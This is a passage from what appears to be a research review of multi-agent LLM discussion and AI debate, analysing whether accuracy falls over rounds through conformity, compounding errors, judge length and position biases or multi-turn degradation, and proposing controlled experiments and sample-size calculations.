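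In three of the six rows, discussion made the average agent more accurate but the group less accurate. This can happen because voting works best when agents make different mistakes. On GSM-Hard, the vote among Qwen agents scored 7.0 points higher than the average agent when agents revised alone, but 2.7 points higher after discussion.

### How Ministral lost its right answers

The sharpest decline was Ministral's on GSM-Hard, where the group's accuracy fell from 27.7% in the first round to 18.3% in the second, then recovered to 20.7% in the third. When agents revised alone, accuracy rose to 48.3%. Unreadable answers can't explain the difference, because they made up less than 1% of answers on this task.

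In the last round, at least one agent had the right answer in 53.0% of cases, but in 32.3% of cases that answer lost the vote. When agents revised alone, at least one had the right answer in 67.0% of cases, up from 57.0% in the first round.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also examined the 100 cases, out of 300, that agents solved by revising alone but not by discussing. In 56 of these, most agents in the discussion group had been right at the start. From this we can estimate that at least 91 verdicts changed, although the net loss was only 21. The first-round score of 27.7% corresponds to 83 right verdicts, at least 56 of which became wrong. Since 62 verdicts were right at the end, at least 35 must have changed from wrong to right.

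The researchers also measured how often individual agents gave up right answers (*e*) and corrected wrong ones (*r*) between the second and third rounds. The table also shows the plateau that the repair model predicts from these rates.

| Model and task | *e* | *r* | Plateau | Agent accuracy, round three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 6.9% | 18.8% | 73% | 56.1% |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 10.9% | 8.0% | 42% | 36.9% |
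| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 70.0% | 10.7% | 13% | 14.4% |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 12.9% | 18.9% | 59% | 59.9% |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 21.4% | 15.8% | 42% | 43.8% |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 14.8% | 17.7% | 54% | 59.0% |

In five of the six rows, agents were already within 6 points of the plateau, so more rounds would change their average accuracy little if the rates stayed the same. But the rates may change, since Ministral's *e* on GSM-Hard rose from 55.5% in the second round to 70.0% in the third.

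On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's agents made no net gain. They started with about 60% of answers right and gave up 12.9% of those, losing 7.7 points, then gained 7.6 points by correcting 18.9% of the other 40%. This casts doubt on one of the paper's conclusions. Bertalanič and Fortuna argue that the vote cancelled the agents' gains, because the agents corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they gave up right ones, yet the group did worse than when agents revised alone.

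### Why discussion might leave average accuracy unchanged

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offered a mathematical explanation for flat curves, which Liu and colleagues extended. In this model, each agent assigns a weight to every possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight, and it gives the answer with that probability. After reading the other agents' answers, it adds weight to each answer it saw.

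For example, suppose an agent has six units of weight on the right answer and four on a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 60%. It then reads answers from five agents with the same belief and adds one unit for each. On average, three are right and two are wrong, so its belief stays at 9/15, or 60%. If all five were wrong, its belief would fall to 40%, and if all five were right, it would rise to 73%, but these changes cancel out on average.

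A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. If belief in the right answer is a martingale, discussion can change what individual agents think, but the average agent is no more accurate after ten rounds than after one. In the repair model, accuracy would instead move towards a plateau.

The result depends on agents treating right and wrong answers alike, apart from how often they see them. Liu and colleagues therefore add a "private critique", in which an agent assesses the arguments for itself and adds weight accordingly. The expected belief in the right answer then changes in each round by

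δ/(*S* + *C*),

where *S* is the agent's total weight before the round and *C* is the weight added during it. The number δ measures how much more weight the critique gives to the right answer than it would if it merely followed the agent's current belief. If δ is zero, belief is a martingale again. If the critique favours wrong answers, δ is negative and belief in the right answer falls.

The total weight grows in every round, so an equally good critique has less effect each time. With a starting weight of 10, 10 units added per round and δ = 1, the first round adds 5.0 percentage points, the second 3.3, the third 2.5 and the tenth 0.9. An agent that starts at 50% reaches about 61% after three rounds and 70% after ten. The total gain grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

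This slowdown follows from the assumption that agents never forget. In the experiments, an agent sees only the answers from the previous round, so its views may not become harder to change with each round. The theorem guarantees at least logarithmic growth when critiques stay above a certain quality, but it doesn't rule out faster growth if they improve.

The training results fit the idea that the critique matters. Liu and colleagues took a model that had learned to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning, and trained another version that also practised choosing between its own conflicting solutions. With five agents based on Qwen3-8B, one round of discussion lowered the first version's average score by 0.6 points compared with a vote on the opening answers, but raised the second version's by 4.9 points. So a model can gain more from a single round if it gets better at judging arguments.

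Liu and colleagues suggest that accuracy sometimes declines in later rounds because agents who read the same material give increasingly similar answers, so the vote corrects fewer individual mistakes. *N* agents whose answers have a correlation of ρ are worth about *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five agents are worth five votes when ρ is zero, 1.7 when it is 0.5 and 1.1 when it is 0.9. The formula comes from an upper limit on the vote's error rate, so it shows how a decline could happen but doesn't prove that one must.

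### How conformity differs from error compounding

Conformity means adopting an answer because others hold it, and it can spread right answers as well as wrong ones. Error compounding occurs when a mistake at one step makes a later step or the final verdict wrong. Conformity can cause errors to compound in a particular discussion, as in the legal case about the pledge on land. But it can also lower a group's accuracy without making the average agent less accurate.

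If five agents each independently answer 60% of questions correctly, and each question has two possible answers, their majority vote is right 68% of the time. If they all copy one agent chosen at random, the average agent is still right 60% of the time, but the vote's accuracy falls to 60%. If they all copy the majority instead, the vote stays at 68% and the average agent rises to that level. Neither kind of copying can push the group below the accuracy of a single agent. Compounding has no such limit, because each new step can add mistakes.

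A debate with one judge doesn't have this problem, because there aren't several votes that could become more alike. The declining accuracy of a group's vote is therefore weak evidence of how a single judge would handle more rounds. A panel of judges who talk to one another could lose accuracy in this way.

Conformity probably explains much of Qwen's and Llama's results on GSM-Hard. Their agents agreed more after discussion than after revising alone, and individual accuracy rose while the benefit of voting shrank. Conformity seems not to explain Ministral's fall on the same task, because its agents matched the previous round's most common answer only 26.5% of the time and agreed less after discussion than after revising alone. The group's final accuracy was also below the 24.7% that a single agent scored on its first attempt.

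The control with unrelated reasoning helps explain Ministral's fall. The average Ministral agent was right 37.3% of the time after revising alone, 25.3% after reading about unrelated problems and 14.4% after reading the other agents' work on the same problem. About half of the drop therefore occurred even when the added text contained no mistakes about the problem being solved. The other half could be due to compounding of the other agents' mistakes, but relevant text might also be more distracting than irrelevant text.

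*M3MAD-Bench* also leaves unclear whether discussion causes errors or only fails to correct them. Li, Duan and colleagues read 100 discussions that ended in a wrong answer and attributed 65 of the failures to agents reinforcing one another's errors. In another 17, a right answer came up but the final selection missed it. If the agents in those 65 discussions were all wrong from the start, though, they might have made the same mistakes alone.

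Most of these results come from small models, and the few tests beyond the basic set-up were mixed. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen3-8B with reasoning on, using 100 questions per task. Discussion raised its accuracy from 86% to 90% on MMLU-Hard, compared with 87% for revising alone, but lowered it from 73% to 72% on GSM-Hard. Its agents changed only 2% to 6% of their answers in each round. A group of five Llama and five Ministral agents reached 62.0% on GSM-Hard by discussing and 50.0% by revising alone, but did worse with discussion on MMLU-Hard.

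With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, no group changed its answer on GSM-Hard between the second and third rounds. By the third round, an average of 96.5% of agents gave their group's most common answer, which was right 58.6% of the time.

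## Telling accumulating error apart from other effects of length

Ministral's agents were less accurate when given reasoning about unrelated problems than when revising alone, so extra text can reduce accuracy even without passing on a mistake. Long debates also differ from short ones in several other ways, each of which can change accuracy by itself or hide a change.

| What else grows or changes | Likely effect on accuracy | Control |
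|---|---|---|
| Words to read | fall | keep the total number of words the same |
| Order of the speeches | either | swap the sides and keep the same last speaker |
| Evidence the judge has seen | rise | show all the evidence at the start |
| Repetition of old points | none | compare with a round that only repeats |
| Turns in a conversation | fall | put the same text in one message |
| Computation | rise | spend it without an opponent |
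| Closeness to the highest possible accuracy | none | choose questions the judge often gets wrong |

Controlling for one cause can change another. For example, if an experiment adds rounds but keeps the total number of words the same, each speech gets shorter, and a debater may have no room to explain a subtle flaw.

### Judges' preferences for length and position

Khan and colleagues noticed that speeches rewritten after criticism won more often but were also much longer, so they couldn't tell whether the speeches had improved. To test the effect of length, they held a tournament between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo on 291 questions, with targets of 100, 200 and 300 words per speech. The longer the speeches, the more often they persuaded the judge, GPT-4-Turbo. For their main experiments, they asked for 100 words and discarded any speech outside the range of 70 to 150.

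A judge's preference for longer arguments distorts verdicts most when one side writes more than the other. Equal word limits prevent that, but a test of more rounds is still also a test of longer transcripts. At 150 words per speech, one round contains up to 300 words and six rounds contain up to 1,800.

Human judges seem less sensitive to length. In a preliminary experiment, Khan's team compared speeches of 80 to 110 words with speeches of 300 to 350. Across all the team's experiments with human judges and GPT-4 debaters, accuracy in finished debates stayed between 86% and 92%, so length is unlikely to have had a large effect.

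Model judges also favoured answers based on the order in which they were presented. When the researchers swapped the two sides and left the arguments unchanged, accuracy could change dramatically, most of all for GPT-3.5-Turbo. They therefore had every debate judged in both orders. This stops the bias from favouring one answer, but it doesn't restore the accuracy lost to it.

Suppose a judge follows the arguments in 80% of debates and is right in 80% of those, and picks whichever answer comes first in the rest. Averaged over both answer orders, its accuracy is 74%. If longer transcripts make it choose by position in 40% of debates, its accuracy drops to 68%, even though the debaters have made no more mistakes. Researchers could check for this by counting how many verdicts change when the answers are swapped, at each number of rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo would be a good model to test first because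 it had the strongest position bias and lost accuracy after the second round.

When the sides take turns, debates of two and four turns end with the same speaker, so they make a fairer comparison than debates of two and three.

### New evidence and old points

In a hidden-information setting, each round adds evidence, which could raise accuracy enough to hide accumulating mistakes. Researchers could keep using such tasks and avoid this problem by choosing the quotations in advance, showing them all to the judge before the first speech, and letting the debaters argue only about what the quotations mean.

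Other rounds add nothing new. Khan and colleagues' debaters repeated quotations even though they were told this gave no advantage. If many rounds are like this, accuracy might stay flat only because the debaters ran out of material.

To test for this, software could paste a reworded copy of the first round into the transcript as a sham second round, so that the judge reads as much text as in a real second round but no new argument. If accuracy were the same after the sham round as after a real one, the new arguments would have made no net difference. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) uses a similar control outside debate, comparing the effect of inserted text with that of an irrelevant block.

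### Models in long conversations

Language models often do worse when they receive information over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 tasks and 15 models. In one task, the model must work out how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the model is first asked only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and then gets the other details one per turn.

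Splitting the tasks lowered scores by 39% on average. When all the pieces arrived in a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

Laban's team split 31 tasks into two to eight pieces and gave them to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini one piece at a time. Both models became much less reliable with just two pieces, and splitting the tasks further made little difference. If each turn had carried a constant risk of error, reliability would have declined gradually.

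Repeating the whole task at the end of the conversation only partly restored GPT-4o's performance. On four types of task, it scored 90.9% when all the pieces came in one message, 59.1% when they came one at a time, and 76.6% when they came one at a time and a final message repeated them all. That final message contained the complete task, just as the single message did, so the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation.

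That conversation contained the model's own premature answers, and Laban and colleagues argue that models rely too heavily on such answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, instead blame miscommunication, in which the model misjudges what the user wants.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested the influence of a model's earlier replies. They gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5, the same kinds of split task. All five scored lower on split tasks, by 13.7 points (Luna) to 22.4 points (Qwen3-14B) on a 100-point scale. The researchers then replaced every reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again.

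Removing the replies raised the average score by 2.7 points, about a seventh of the 18.6 points lost on average to splitting. In a subset of 264 conversations, the gain was 6.9 points when the single word replaced each reply and 6.8 points when the researchers repeated the word to match the original reply's length. The gain therefore came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening them.

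Earlier replies sometimes helped. Removing them raised scores by 22 points on tasks that required calling software functions but lowered them by 13 points on programming tasks. It also lowered DeepSeek V3.2's average by 15 points.

Some models perform well in long conversations. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that search documents for evidence and found at least one that kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of personal assistants with long histories, GPT-5 gave a correct, well-grounded answer at all three stages of the conversation in 76 of 100 cases, while open models deteriorated more.

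*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) seems to contradict this, since GPT-5's score in medical conversations fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. But the later questions were real patients' follow-ups, which may have been harder than the first ones. Isolating the effect of conversation length would require keeping the questions the same while varying the length.

In debate, these problems probably affect debaters more than judges. A judge who reads a finished debate gets the whole transcript in one message, as in the condition where Laban's models kept 95.1% of their score. A judge who asks questions between rounds is more like the models that received one piece at a time.

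### More computation and limited room to improve

Longer debates use more computation, which can raise accuracy even without useful criticism. Arcadia Alignment addressed this by giving the proposer a larger thinking budget. Elasky and colleagues instead added a second consultant, which independently solved the programming problem and defended its solution. With Qwen3.5-35B as the judge, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 to 0.717, a difference small enough to be due to chance. With the weaker Qwen3-4B, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638. Adding a second consultant rather than a critic therefore did not reproduce the gain from debate.

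In discussions without a judge, computation seems to matter more. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave a single agent ten times the usual token budget to check its own work, and it did at least as well as a full discussion at a fraction of the cost.

More thinking doesn't always offset the difficulty of a long task. In *The Tasteful Agent* (2026), models compared possible next steps in a project and were less accurate when the right choice depended on work further in the future. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting changed accuracy by −0.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and +2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

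High starting accuracy can hide both harm and benefit. A judge that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 percentage points from another round. Bertalanič and Fortuna criticise early work on multi-agent debate for this problem, since it often used school maths problems that the models could already solve.

Harder questions leave more room for accuracy to rise, but the way researchers select them can bias the result. If they keep the questions that a judge got wrong in a trial run, some of those wrong answers will have been bad luck, so accuracy will rise in the next run whatever the debaters say. Researchers should use one set of runs to choose the questions and another to measure the effect of debate.

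### How Sinha's experiment separates mistakes from length

Sinha and colleagues' running-total test is a way to measure whether mistakes cause further mistakes. In each turn, the model receives a five-letter word, looks up its value in a list and adds that value to the total.

The model's score drops only when it makes a new mistake, not when an old one persists. Suppose the true total is 50, but the record of the conversation gives it as 60, and the next word is worth 7. The model gets credit for answering 67, even though the true total is 57, because it correctly updated the number it was given.

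The researchers also controlled what the record contained. When all the totals in it were correct, any loss of accuracy between the first turn and turn 100 came from length alone. When some were wrong, the record was just as long, so any further loss came from the mistakes.

In models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, accuracy at turn 100 was nearly perfect when all the earlier totals in the history were correct, but it fell as the share of wrong totals increased. This suggests that the earlier mistakes reduced accuracy and that length alone had almost no effect on these models. An ordinary run would have shown accuracy falling, but not how much of the fall was due to each cause.

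The Qwen3 reasoning models may have avoided this effect because their written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Keeping only the most recent turns in the record also helped models that did not reason. This works for running totals because each total depends only on the previous one. A judge often has to compare a late statement in a debate with an early one, so it can't do without the earlier turns as easily.

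Rechecking earlier answers helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen reasoning models often failed at the check itself, sometimes because of arithmetic mistakes. Another round of criticism in a debate has similar drawbacks, because the correction makes the record longer and can be wrong.

Clustering of mistakes is much weaker evidence that one mistake causes the next. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. Differences in difficulty between problems could produce almost the same figures, even if no mistake influenced another. For example, if 92% of problems had a constant 2% risk of error per step and 8% had a constant 18% risk, the error rate would be 3.1% after correct steps and 9.0% after wrong ones.

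*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes the same criticism of studies that only observe errors. It gives more weight to experiments that insert mistakes and to comparisons that keep the model and the task the same.

### Planting a mistake in a debate

A similar experiment in debate would start with two copies of an opening that differ in one sentence. In the debate about the lighthouse keeper, Alice might make a false statement about how much oil was in the tank in one copy, and a true statement of the same length in the other. The debaters would then continue from each copy. After every round, researchers would record whether Bob had challenged the sentence, whether Alice had built a new argument on it, and which verdict the judge would give.

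In the repair model, if *e* and *r* are constant, each round multiplies the gap in accuracy between the two groups by 1 − *e* − *r*. With *e* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.20, a 40-point gap shrinks to 30 points after one round and 9.5 points after five. Without repair, it would still be 31 points after five rounds, and would shrink only because the debates with the true sentence gradually pick up mistakes of their own.

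Constant rates of mistakes and corrections can't make the gap grow, so if it did grow, the planted mistake would be making later mistakes more likely or later corrections less likely.

Researchers would also need to know how often debaters make such mistakes unprompted. Suppose each round has a 10% chance of containing one, and each mistake lowers final accuracy by 15 points. Over six rounds, mistakes would then lower accuracy by about 9 points, which researchers could compare with the decline in ordinary debates.

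A planted mistake might be easier to spot than a natural one, especially if the debater would never have written it. Sinha's team had a similar problem when models wrote out their working, because a planted total could contradict the working beside it. They generated working to match the planted totals and found that earlier mistakes still lowered accuracy. In debate, the most convincing mistakes to plant would probably be real ones from other debates on the same question.

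### Replacing a mistake and continuing

Researchers can also start with a debate that contains a real mistake, correct the mistake, and let the debate continue from there. In the closest published test, Li and colleagues took 237 conversations in which splitting the task had lowered the score, replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", and had the model rewrite everything after it.

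Of these replacements, 57.6% left the score unchanged, 31.5% raised it and 10.8% lowered it. Among the conversations with a right-or-wrong answer, 48.4% had at least one reply whose removal turned failure into success. Old replies could matter about as much as recent ones.

But luck could account for much of the 48.4%. The researchers chose conversations that had failed and tried about six replacements in each. If a failed conversation had a 10% chance of succeeding each time the model simply tried again, six attempts would produce at least one success 47% of the time. Results did vary between attempts, since when the researchers repeated 60 of the most influential replacements twice more, all three results agreed in only 43 cases.

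A debate experiment would therefore need as many replays with nothing changed as replays with a step replaced. It should also include debates that ended in the right verdict, because if every original verdict was wrong, replacing a step can't lower accuracy. The step should be replaced with a correct statement of similar length rather than deleted, because deleting a reply removes its useful content along with its mistakes.

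### Checking the parts against the whole

Another method is to have different judges assess each step without seeing the other steps, as Ought did, and use their verdicts to predict how often the whole argument is sound. If each of five steps is right 95% of the time, the no-repair formula predicts that 77% of arguments contain no mistake. If fewer complete arguments than predicted are free of mistakes, that would suggest that mistakes lead to more mistakes. If more arguments than predicted reach the right conclusion, some mistakes were probably repaired or didn't matter.

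Uneven difficulty can also raise the observed figure. If half of the arguments have perfect steps and the other half have steps that are right 90% of the time, steps are still right 95% of the time on average, but 80% of the arguments are sound. The prediction should therefore use a separate error rate for each question instead of one average.

The judges also need a rule for steps that follow correctly from a false premise. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, classifies a turn as a "cascade error" if it is right in itself but fails because an earlier result was wrong. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's errors, and cascade errors were the largest group of these. Similar labels in debate transcripts would separate inherited mistakes from new ones, although labels alone can't show that an old mistake caused a new one.

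### An experiment that could separate the causes

No single control rules out every other explanation, but one experiment could combine several controls. It would vary the number of rounds, the total number of words and whether the opening contains a planted mistake. Each cell of this table gives the length of one speech.

| Total words in the debate | 2 rounds | 6 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 150 | 50 |
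| 1,800 | 450 | 150 |

The honest debater's opening would contain a false sentence in half of the debates in each cell and a true one in the other half. The judge would see all the evidence from the start and read each debate in both orders. Both sides would write at the same time, so neither would have the last word. The total budget for private reasoning would be the same for both numbers of rounds.

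Comparing the two rows would show the effect of longer speeches, and comparing the two columns would show the effect of dividing the same number of words into more rounds. The effect of more rounds may differ between models. When Sinha and colleagues fixed the total number of additions and varied the number of turns, Qwen3 32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3 12B did best with very few turns or very many.

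The planted mistake would help to explain any change. The following accuracies are invented, and the total number of words is the same throughout.

| Pattern | True sentence, 2 → 6 rounds | False sentence, 2 → 6 rounds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later rounds repair the mistake | 80% → 80% | 70% → 77% | 10 → 3 points |
| The mistake leads to others | 80% → 77% | 70% → 58% | 10 → 19 points |
| Accuracy falls equally in both groups | 80% → 74% | 70% → 64% | 10 → 10 points |

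The second pattern would be the clearest sign of compounding, because in it the planted mistake lowers accuracy more as the debate continues. Other causes, such as a weak judge's trouble with many turns, should lower accuracy in both groups.

The third pattern could mean that the judge follows six short rounds less well than two long ones, or that each round brings new mistakes that nobody corrects. Counting the natural mistakes would help separate these explanations. If the four extra rounds add an average of 0.4 mistakes per debate, and each mistake lowers accuracy by 10 points, then mistakes explain 4 of the 6 points lost, and the other 2 need another explanation.

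### How many debates it would take

Small effects require large experiments. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two separate groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)]/(*p* − *q*)²

debates, where *p* and *q* are the two true accuracies. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 debates at each length. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900, because a difference about a third as large needs roughly ten times as many debates.

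Using the same questions at both lengths reduces the number needed, because only verdicts that change between lengths affect the comparison. The number of questions needed is roughly 7.84*c*/*d*², where *c* is the share of verdicts that change and *d* is the net change in accuracy. If 10% of verdicts change, about 870 questions are enough to detect a net fall of 3 points. If 20% change, about 1,740 are needed. Bertalanič and Fortuna used McNemar's test, which is a test of this kind, to compare discussion with its controls.

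The next table uses both formulas to calculate the smallest drop from 80% accuracy that experiments of the sizes already described would probably detect, by number of questions.

| Experiment | Questions at each length or level | With different questions | With the same questions, if 20% of verdicts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ought, trees of subclaims | about 50 | 25 points | 18 points |
| Elasky and colleagues, puzzles | 120 | 16 points | 11 points |
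| Wen and colleagues, human critiques | 320 | 9 points | 7 points |
| Khan and colleagues, one to six rounds | 400 | 8 points | 6 points |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2024, nothing hidden | 640 | 7 points | 5 points |
| Elasky and colleagues, code | 976 | 5 points | 4 points |

The four larger experiments could detect a 10-point fall in accuracy, but even the largest would probably miss a 3-point fall unless fewer than 20% of verdicts changed. In Elasky's programming debates, the rebuttals changed only 3.7% of verdicts when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, so 976 problems were enough to detect a net change of about 1.7 points. The lack of a measurable effect with that judge is therefore fairly informative. When Qwen3-4B was the judge, 13.4% of verdicts changed, and the smallest detectable change was about 3.3 points.

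The experiment with planted mistakes would need more debates because it compares two gaps, each of which is uncertain. Detecting the invented increase from 10 to 19 points would take about 770 debates for each combination of rounds and planted sentence, or roughly 3,100 in total. These debates could be split between the two word totals if the pattern were the same for both. Starting the two versions from the same question and opening would reduce the number needed.

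In training experiments, adding questions can't make up for having few training runs, because all the answers from one run come from the same trained model. The experiments by DeepMind and Wells's team had few runs, which limits what they can show.
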